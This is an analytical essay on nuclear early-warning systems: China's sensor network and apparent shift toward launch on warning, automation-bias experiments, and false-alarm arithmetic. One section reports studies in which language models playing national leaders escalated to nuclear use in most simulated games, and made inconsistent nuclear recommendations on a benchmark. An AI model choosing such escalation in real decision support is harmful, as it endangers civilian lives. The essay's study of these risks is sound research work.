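China's first warning radars came out of Project 640, an anti-missile programme that Mao Zedong ordered in 1964. According to CSIS, one began operating in 1974 and another in 1977, but China ended the programme in 1982. It has built most of its present network since 2009.

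The satellites belong to the Huoyan ("fire eyes") programme, which China officially describes as testing communications technology. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, puts their number at three to five, over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific. The Pentagon counted at least one in 2019 and three by 2022, and thinks China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025.

Their positions matter as much as their number. To see the American ICBM fields in and around Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, a satellite above the equator has to be near the 180-degree meridian or east of it. The Earth blocks the view from satellites over the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. If China has only one satellite far enough east over the Pacific, losing it would end infrared warning of launches from those fields. Satellites over these three regions would also miss most of the Atlantic, where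 American missile submarines can patrol, so the press claim of "planet-wide coverage" is doubtful.

Saunders counted four large ground-based radars in 2021. By 2025, he and David Logan, a scholar at Tufts University, counted at least seven at six sites, including Korla in the far west and Huanan in the north-east. Chinese reports put the radars' range at about 4,000 km. They can track satellites as well as missiles.

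The best-known figures for the network's speed come from the Department of War's latest annual report on the Chinese military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). It states that the satellites can "reportedly" detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert goes to a command centre within three to four minutes. Erickson (2025) lists these figures among the report's new or newly confirmed disclosures, but "reportedly" is weaker than confirmation. The report cites no test, and it is unclear whether the three to four minutes start at launch or at detection. The figures are plausible, since American satellites can detect a launch in under a minute, but they are estimates rather than measured results.

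If the minutes do start at launch, simple orbital mechanics gives a rough timetable for an ICBM flying about 9,800 km from North Dakota to the new Chinese silos near Hami:

| Time after launch | Event | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | Satellite detects the rocket | 31.5 minutes |
| 4 minutes | Alert reaches a command centre | 29 minutes |
| 22 minutes | Radar near the silos detects the warhead | 11 minutes |
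| 33 minutes | Warhead arrives | 0 |

If sending the order and launching the missiles took four minutes, leaders would have 25 minutes to decide if they acted on the satellite alert alone, or seven if they waited for radar confirmation. A submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 km away would arrive in only about 20 minutes, though radars near the coast might detect it early in its flight.

### From riding out an attack to launching on warning

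For decades China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later, even if that took days or weeks. Saunders explains that its leaders cared more about preventing an unauthorised launch than about launching quickly. The military stored warheads apart from missiles and hid the missiles in caves and tunnels. Chinese leaders thought a few surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack, so a few minutes' warning made little difference. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security calls the ability to launch promptly a major departure from this policy.

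The Chinese military's term for launch on warning is "early warning counterstrike", and the evidence that China is moving towards it includes silos and launch exercises as well as sensors. Zhang (2026) estimates in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China has about 620 warheads and has built some 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs since 2020. The Pentagon thinks more than 100 of these silos now hold missiles. In December 2024 the PLA launched several ICBMs in quick succession, as it would need to do to empty its silos before an attack landed. Liang (2026) notes a similar test in September 2023 in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Gorgoń describes a drill in which a brigade fired its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the enemy warheads were due.

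Other evidence fits China's older policy of retaliating after absorbing a nuclear strike. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, cites research showing that Chinese missile crews also practise launching after a nuclear strike, in simulated radioactive contamination. In 2024 China had an estimated 24 warheads mounted on missiles, a small share of its arsenal. Greater readiness would also help China retaliate quickly after an attack, so readiness drills alone do not show whether it plans to launch on warning or after a strike.

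Cheng concludes that China is probably adopting launch on warning. The Pentagon says only that China "probably made progress" towards it in 2024. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) finds that China has the warning sensors, ready missiles and fast command system needed for a "rudimentary" version, but does not appear to have made the shift yet. Gorgoń draws on Logan and Saunders to argue that the old model is ending, a stronger conclusion than theirs. There is good evidence that China is acquiring the capability, but much less that its leaders have decided when, or whether, they would use it.

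### Is launch on warning compatible with no first use?

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It repeated the pledge in November 2025.

Chinese officials and military writers have disagreed about whether launch on warning would break China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that China could launch once it was certain that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles, even if none had exploded. They considered this consistent with the pledge because the enemy would have attacked first. In 2019, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said launch on warning would violate no first use and called on all nuclear powers to give up the practice.

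The 2013 argument is sound if the attack is real. The enemy would have launched first, and its warheads would also explode first, while China's missiles were still in flight. But if the warning were false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons by any definition. Under the older policy, explosions on Chinese soil would have confirmed the attack before China retaliated. Under launch on warning, keeping its no-first-use pledge depends on how accurate the sensors are and how accurately people and software interpret their data.

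The system could also correctly detect a missile but misidentify its warhead. The 2013 text requires certainty that the missiles are nuclear, but infrared satellites and radars cannot detect what a missile carries. A launch from an American ICBM site strongly suggests a nuclear warhead, because all American ICBMs carry them. The launch site would be less useful for identifying the non-nuclear hypersonic missiles that the United States wants, because rockets launch them too. Saunders warned in 2021 that mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one is especially dangerous for a country that launches on warning.

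### Why a new warning system may be riskier

American crews learned to recognise false alarms by dealing with many of them. China has a much shorter record with its satellites. Even if a new system ran for five years without a serious false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as three every five years, at 95 per cent confidence.

A failure is also harder to interpret in a small network. If a satellite over the Pacific stopped transmitting during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officers might not know whether it had broken down or the United States had disabled it before an attack. Gorgoń points out that a network with so few satellites is both fragile and a tempting target. Spare satellites would reduce the danger, because losing one would not blind China and would give its leaders less reason to hurry.

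Chinese researchers know about false alarms, but many seem more worried about missing a real attack. The Jamestown Foundation cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers were mainly concerned with missed detections. More recently, according to Jamestown, an official at the Chinese missile force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Proposed remedies for false alarms are mostly technical, such as better filtering of infrared images or machine learning that combines data from several sensors.

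American commanders require two physically different kinds of sensor to agree, and the remedies could weaken this check. Jamestown thinks China probably has no such requirement, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot be very confident about this. The Nanjing platform collects launch alerts and tracks from separate systems. It could support the check by showing headquarters which sensor produced each one, or undermine it by merging them into a single assessment. China could protect the check by having separate software assess the satellite and radar data, which Jamestown lists among the signs to look for.

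Cheng thinks Xi Jinping would be reluctant to let officers launch nuclear weapons without his approval, given how far he has centralised power. Requiring his approval would make an unauthorised launch less likely, but officers would have to reach and brief him within minutes. He may also have reason to doubt what they tell him. He has dismissed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, and in 2023 officers from the navy and air force replaced its senior leaders.

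A call to Washington could help resolve a doubtful warning, but the two militaries have not always been in contact. The Pentagon reports that the PLA ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in late 2024. China did notify the United States before it test-fired an ICBM into the Pacific that September. Exchanging such notices regularly would give both sides' warning crews modest but useful protection.

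### The case for protecting vulnerable silos

The argument for better warning starts with how easily the United States could destroy China's silos. Asia Times cites research by Ryan Snyder, who estimates that one American nuclear warhead would have a better than 90 per cent chance of destroying a Chinese silo. At exactly 90 per cent, one warhead aimed at each of the 320 new silos would leave about 32 intact. Two at each would leave about three, if each warhead succeeded or failed independently. In the model described in CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, no more than two or three Chinese ICBMs are expected to survive a first strike, even if China filled all its new silos.

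The silos would force the United States to use more warheads in a first strike, 640 if it aimed two at each silo. But CSIS argues that they add little to China's ability to retaliate unless China has reliable warning and can launch in time. This is a strong reason to believe that China wants at least the option of launching on warning. Zhang thinks the whole build-up is driven mainly by China's fear that its forces would not survive.

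Jacob Mezey, writing for the Atlantic Council, argues that China's new sensors could strengthen crisis stability, because the United States would have less to gain by striking first if China could launch before the warheads landed. The argument is sound about American incentives. It is less reassuring about false alarms, because the silo missiles are safe only if Chinese leaders are willing to act on a warning within minutes.

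China could get some of the benefit of early warning without launching. An alert 29 minutes before impact would give its leaders time to reach shelters and some mobile missile crews time to leave their bases. These steps could be reversed if the alert was false, although the United States might detect the movement by satellite and take it for preparation to attack. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* dropped the passage on launching before enemy warheads explode but still called for high alert. Cheng reads this as a sign that China wants to be able to launch early without committing itself to do so. Its leaders could then wait whenever they doubted a warning, at the risk of losing nearly all the missiles in the silos if the attack was real.

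## Experiments on trust in automation and on escalation

How far a false alarm goes up a chain of command depends partly on how readily people accept a computer's judgement. Researchers have measured this readiness, but mostly in people who have never worked at a warning console. Others have studied how people react to automated nuclear threats, and what choices language models make when they play national leaders.

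### Identifying aircraft with advice from an AI

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from pictures whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, a "team member" then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

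Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people knew more about it. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who know a little would be overconfident, and those who know a lot would be better at judging when to check it. The results roughly matched this prediction. The researchers combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge into one score. With other characteristics held equal, people with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. It also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right.

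These rates understate how often people accepted advice that contradicted them. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so about half of it contradicted the participant's first answer. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants changed their answers in almost half of all disagreements.

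However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and the curve combines good and bad changes. The most knowledgeable people may have relied on the AI too little. They were also a small group, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Most participants were bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five when guessing would have produced 2.5, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

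### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. As a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

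Kahn and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that military education and training with AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets knew more about AI and were less likely to think it more accurate than people. But knowledge of AI did not predict who made these errors, so the explanation may be something else about cadets, such as their general training or the kind of person who applies to West Point. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The statistical analysis adjusts for this, but the measure of skill is based on only five practice rounds, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

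The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were trusting a label. The researchers had set the accuracy at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. A warning officer who has heard that new software passed its tests would be in much the same position, with no time during an alert to find out what the tests covered.

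People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. In the experiment, they classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians' as aversion to correct AI advice.

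Those two figures are almost certainly far too high, and how often cadets reject good advice remains unknown. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who was initially right, and kept the answer when the AI agreed, would therefore count as rejecting correct advice. The number of rounds suggests that this happened often. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it must include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

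The comparison has other weaknesses. The cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets were students looking at still pictures, with nothing at stake. Perhaps most important for missile warning, the advice was wrong half the time. Real warning software would be right far more often, which could make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

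### Threats that a computer would carry out

A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons may be bluffing, because the other side could retaliate. Handing the launch to a computer might make the threat more believable, since the computer would follow its program whatever the consequences. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in Britain with two samples of the public and one of members of parliament.

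All the participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read versions in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does. In one version he makes the final decision, and in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early warning system detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

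In the first study, of 800 people, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the threat that Putin would carry out himself. It also raised the share of people strongly opposed to crossing his red line from 11 to 20 per cent. The perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO stayed within the line, rose by over 13 points.

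The first study may have exaggerated these effects, because one sentence in it stressed that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second study of about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third study used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament (MPs):

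| Average estimate by MPs | Putin decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO does not | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify. Nine points is only about ten MPs, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

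The accident estimates measure people's fears, not how often such a system would fail. The scenario also made the threat unusually convincing, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find it hard to prove what its launch software would do. Still, the public samples provide some evidence that a leader could gain from appearing to give up control, a motive for automation unrelated to speed. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test software that only warns a leader and leaves the decision to them, which might not have the same effect.

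### Language models as national leaders

Research on language models in simulated crises began in earnest in 2024. That year, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne ran longer games with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

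In 21 games the models led two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible learned that it was accidental.

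At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. When one side took a nuclear step, even just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one of them. In the other two, the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to that level.

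GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. With a deadline, its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not account for the whole change.

The rules of the game favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won outright, even if it had used a nuclear strike to gain it. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One leader was described as having a "high" tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may simply have been playing the game well. A related objection is that the Cold War setting had primed the models.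 Payne replies that they behaved differently from one another under the same briefings. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the briefings could still have made all of them more aggressive.

Payne had no human players for comparison, but people also use nuclear weapons in war games. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2023 study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which human teams could hack an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The two games are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that Payne's figure of 95 per cent is high and that zero would be the wrong baseline.

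### A later test with much less nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of long games. The team came from CSIS and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises, and the researchers varied the country the model was advising. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

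In the study by Jensen and colleagues, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its crisis answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. These are shares of answers, whereas Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, so the figures are not directly comparable. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the rewards for escalation, the deadlines, or the way one side's escalation provoked the other's.

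The answers were also inconsistent. All five attempts at a crisis question produced the same recommendation only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. In a small follow-up check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

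Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations by about four percentage points. Payne observed a far larger change in the same direction under deadlines. Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

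Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and their format ruled out steps a real adviser would often suggest, such as asking for more information or calling an ally. The listed options did not include "wait and check the radar", which may be the most useful advice because warnings are often doubtful.

### What this means for military software

A sensor classifier estimates how likely it is that readings come from a missile, and its errors depend on the sensor, the weather and the training data. Unlike a chatbot in a war game, it does not choose military actions against an opponent. Whether a chatbot chooses nuclear strikes or restraint in a game is therefore no evidence about whether a classifier would mistake sunlit cloud for a rocket plume.

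The simulations are more relevant to decision-support tools, such as a language model that drafts options for a commander. Given the instability that Jensen and colleagues found, two headquarters could ask the same tool the same question, and only one of them might be advised to use nuclear weapons. Staff could check for this in seconds by asking the question several times and comparing the answers. Engineers could instead set the tool to give its most probable answer every time, but this would hide the disagreement without improving the answer.

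Payne's results are a good reason to test such a tool with a deadline in the prompt, since a missile warning always comes with one. A model that seems restrained without a deadline may recommend something else when it is told that missiles will land in ten minutes. These experiments cannot show how a commander would respond to the model's advice, because nobody had to decide whether to take it.

### A test with real warning crews

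Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" of how AI affects nuclear stability. None of the experiments described here tested working warning crews using adaptive software with only minutes to decide. Such a test is possible, but it should use a simulator with no connection to the live warning network, because the 1979 alarm began when a simulated attack reached real displays.

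The researchers could show some crews separate satellite and radar readings, others the same readings with an AI assessment and a confidence score, and a third group only a single fused assessment. All crews would have about two minutes to report. Nearly all the events would be harmless, such as space launches, falling rocket bodies and sunlit cloud, with an occasional simulated attack. Very rarely, the software would report an attack that the sensor readings did not support, or miss one that they did.

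The test should last for months. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and sometimes too little later, so results from a single afternoon could mislead. Halfway through, engineers would retrain the software so that it recognised a new missile but began to mistake one type of space launch for an attack. They would tell only half the crews about the update. If the crews kept accepting the software's reports at the old rate, their trust in the earlier version would have carried over to a version that no longer warranted it.

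Before some shifts, crews would also hear a briefing about a worsening crisis. The researchers would record what each crew reported, how long it took and whether anyone opened the raw sensor readings. They could then find out whether crews used the time saved by faster software to check the warning or passed it on sooner.

The main difficulty would be finding enough crews. Suppose crews accepted 18 per cent of false alerts with one display and 8 per cent with another, like the civilians and cadets in the aircraft experiment. The researchers would need about 180 false alerts per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With one false alert per crew, that means about 180 crews per display, probably more than any warning force could spare. Giving each crew many false alerts would reduce that number, but it would also teach the crews to distrust the software, and the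 danger comes from software that is almost always right. The time each crew spends on the raw readings would be a useful second measure, since the researchers could record it for every event, including the harmless ones.

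## How faster warning changes a nuclear crisis

There are no tests on working crews, so the dispute over whether faster warning makes a crisis safer rests mainly on reasoning, past cases and arithmetic. Both sides accept that a few minutes could matter a great deal, but they disagree about what leaders and armed forces would do with the time that software saves.

### The case for earlier warning

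If software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders get more time to think before responding. Horowitz explains this benefit using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. The extra minutes might also let a crew find out that a warning is false. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or badly trained people make errors, so giving some tasks to an algorithm could reduce mistakes.

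*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, estimates that carrying out a launch order takes 5 to 15 of the roughly 30 minutes that an ICBM attack would allow. Faster communications could therefore save up to ten minutes. Faster detection would save much less, since satellites already detect a launch within about a minute. But a slower order leaves more time for someone to cancel it. The study describes how a fault in one AI system could give launch authority to the wrong officer, and a second system could then send out the order with little time for anyone to stop it.

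AI would save the most time before any launch. In October 1962, after an American U-2 photographed Soviet forces in Cuba, at least 36 hours passed before analysts alerted senior officials, because they first had to receive, process and interpret the film. Software that sorts satellite images could shorten such a delay, or spot missile trucks leaving their bases. These signs are ambiguous because an exercise can look like preparation for war, but leaders would have hours rather than minutes to find out which it was.

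*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) replies that the stabilising scenarios depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rival nuclear powers seldom have. This is a good objection to using AI in diplomacy or arms-control verification, where the other side has to believe the results. It is a weaker objection to using AI to improve early warning, because a country can train its software to tell sunlit clouds from missile launches without its rival's trust. Shanahan also counts better early warning among AI's possible benefits, but expects the risks of much faster nuclear decisions to outweigh the benefits.

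### What an alarm means in peace and in a crisis

How much a leader should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, as well as on the sensors. In an example with invented numbers, a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks. It raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 one-hour periods without an attack, or about once every 11 years.

In quiet times, let the chance of an attack in any period be one in ten million. Ten million such periods would contain one attack and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 1 per cent of the time. In a crisis, let the chance rise to one in 10,000. Ten million periods like that would contain 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and still about 100 false alarms. An alarm would now be real about 91 per cent of the time. The general formula is

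chance that an alarm is real = (D × A) ÷ (D × A + F × (1 − A))

Here D is the chance of detecting a real attack, A is the chance of an attack beforehand and F is the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. Suppose better software then cuts false alarms tenfold:

| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real in quiet times | Chance that an alarm is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One period in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |
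| One period in 1,000,000 | 9% | 99% |

A false alarm in a crisis may look the same as one in peacetime, but leaders have far more reason to believe it. Better warning software makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes those that remain easier to believe.

Whether the new software is an improvement depends on how much certainty leaders require before they launch. In a crisis lasting ten days, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in 420 with the old software and one in 4,200 with the new. If leaders would launch at 90 per cent confidence, they would act on an alarm from either, and the new software would make a mistaken launch ten times less likely. If they required 95 per cent, only an alarm from the new software would be enough by itself, so the chance of a mistaken launch would rise from zero to about one in 4,200. Real leaders would not apply a fixed percentage,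 but they might well treat an alarm from a system with an excellent record as grounds for acting.

Better sensors do limit how far leaders misread an alarm when they have misjudged their opponent. If leaders put the chance of an attack at one in 10,000 when it was really one in 100,000, they would believe an alarm from the old system was 91 per cent likely to be real, when the correct figure was about 50 per cent. With the new system, they would believe it was 99 per cent likely to be real, when the correct figure was 91 per cent.

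The false-alarm rate may also change in a crisis, when armed forces launch more missiles in exercises, opponents jam sensors, and commanders may accept weaker evidence to get faster reports. If the old system's false-alarm rate rose tenfold, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to about 50 per cent, but leaders who relied on the system's peacetime record would still put it at 91 per cent.

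### When two sensors share a mistake

If a satellite system and a radar each report a false attack in one of every 1,000 periods (again an invented number), and their errors are independent, both will report one in the same period only once in a million periods.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's errors have a shared cause, such as a faulty update to software that both use. These shared errors would produce a joint false alarm in one period in 20,000 (0.05 × 1/1,000). Separate errors that happened to coincide would add very little. Joint false alarms would therefore be about 50 times as frequent as before, although each sensor's own error rate would be unchanged.

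In the crisis described above, a leader who assumed that the sensors were independent would think a joint alarm was 99 per cent likely to be real, when the correct figure would be about 66 per cent. Each sensor would have to become about 50 times more accurate to make up for the shared errors and bring joint false alarms back down to one in a million.

Shared errors can come from a common contractor, the same simulated training data or a single cyberattack. Shanahan warns that a mistake in one model can also spread to others that use its output, so that a small error low in the chain has a large effect near the top. But connections between systems can also catch errors. A program that compared the radar's raw readings with the satellite's could flag a disagreement within a second, provided it received them before other software merged them.

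### Where the saved minutes might go

McDonnell and colleagues also say the extra time could disappear. If one country uses AI to assess and decide faster, its rivals have reason to do the same, and every leader may end up with less time. They cite a precedent from early in the Cold War, when the shift from bombers to long-range missiles cut the time American leaders would have had from several hours to roughly 20 minutes.

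The deadline for a decision depends on the missile's flight time, so faster software does not itself bring it forward. Staff may use up the minutes it saves by adding another briefing or more options for the leader to consider, and a government that was once too slow to launch on warning may now be able to. An opponent may respond by moving submarines closer, which would shorten the flight time and cancel a saving of one or two minutes.

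In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that interceptors designed to hit missiles during the boost phase would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes, and so more likely to end in nuclear war. Firing such an interceptor does have to be nearly automatic, but it isn't a decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who expected interceptors to stop one or two missiles might feel able to wait and find out who had fired them and why. The defence would be much less reassuring in an attack by hundreds of missiles, because it could stop only a few.

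Horowitz doubts that armed forces would let machines hurry them into nuclear war, because leaders want to keep control over escalation and militaries test their systems rigorously to make sure they work. This argument is persuasive about a formal decision to automate a launch, but less so about gradual changes in procedure, each of which may look sensible to the officers who make it. Horowitz also expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks with automation, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples.

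### Trusting software too much, or too little

Horowitz thinks the danger to nuclear stability is greatest early on, when people trust a new technology too much. The later period of too little trust is also risky, because a crew that distrusts good software might ignore its evidence that an alarm is false. He expects people's trust to move closer to the software's real performance as they gain experience with it.

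In an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better. People who had it missed events that it failed to mention, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In a later experiment, West Point cadets made fewer errors of this kind than civilians, which gives some hope that selection or training can help. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

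Users can misunderstand even a correct answer from an AI system. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who asks a system whether a nuclear attack is "likely". The system applies the word to any chance above 50 per cent and answers yes, but the leader takes it to mean something closer to certainty. Stating the probability as a number would remove that misunderstanding, but the number would still depend on someone's estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm.

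SIPRI argues that software that advises commanders may bias them towards acting if it recommends an action without showing its reasons. In a crisis they cannot easily question advice that nobody can explain, and rejecting it may feel riskier than following it. The training data could make this worse, because most of it comes from peacetime, and McDonnell and colleagues point out that the same act can mean different things in peace and war. A massive cyberattack might look like grounds for nuclear retaliation in peacetime, but during a bloody war it could be a step down from bombing.

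In response, they suggest training advisory software to favour de-escalation. By their account, most of President Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war, and only a few argued against military action. An AI adviser could ensure that leaders always heard the case for restraint. This bias would be useful for working through options over several days but harmful in a missile detector, because officers who knew that the software leaned towards "no attack" would have to guess how much to correct for it.

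### Warning sensors as targets

Better sensors also give an enemy more reason to destroy them. In *Taking LEO Off the Board*, a study of Russian thinking about war in space, Stein (2026) writes that Moscow has long regarded attacks on American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. Soviet planners designed weapons to destroy the few American warning satellites. Writers in a Russian defence ministry journal now discuss blinding satellites with lasers, jamming them and striking their ground stations, although much of this discussion is about commercial networks such as Starlink that have helped Ukraine.

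The loss of a satellite's signal can itself be a sign of nuclear attack, because an attacker might disable the satellite first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal would be lost this way in half of all nuclear attacks, but would be lost in only one in 1,000 periods without an attack. The loss would then be 500 times as likely during an attack. In a crisis where the chance of an attack had been one in 10,000, losing the signal would raise that chance to about 5 per cent before any sensor had detected a missile.

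The same silence would be much weaker evidence of a nuclear attack if the two countries were already fighting a conventional war in which each attacked the other's satellites. If satellites went silent in one period in ten even without a nuclear attack, a silence would raise the chance of one only to about 0.05 per cent. The danger is that the attacker may assume the lower figure and the victim the higher one.

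Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian warning radar station in 2024, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only somewhat reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and the attack could not have been the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. An American attack on the same station would have alarmed Russia much more.

The usual technical answer to attacks on warning satellites is a large constellation, since losing one satellite among hundreds leaves only a small gap. Stein argues that large constellations also push Russia towards weapons that could destroy many satellites at once, including a nuclear weapon in orbit, though exploding one would also damage Russia's own satellites. Russia has already placed a satellite in an unusual orbit at the edge of the Van Allen radiation belt, possibly to test electronics for such a weapon, but the satellite appears to have failed.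 A constellation may therefore remove the reason for a small attack on warning satellites but make a very large one more attractive.

### Why a weak defence can alarm an opponent

Missile defence matters most to an opponent that fears a first strike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 400 interceptors, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, and its rival has 1,000 warheads.

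| Situation | Warheads in flight | Shots | Warheads expected to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival launches everything | 1,000 | One at each of 400 warheads | 800 |
| Rival retaliates after losing 90% of its force | 100 | Four at each warhead | About 6 |

The interceptors would stop only a fifth of the warheads in a full attack. If the rival could launch only what survived a first strike, they would stop about 94 per cent, because all four shots at a given warhead miss only one time in 16. The rival can see that about 800 warheads would get through if it launched on warning, and six if it waited. A defence that cannot stop a full attack may therefore still push an opponent towards launching sooner.

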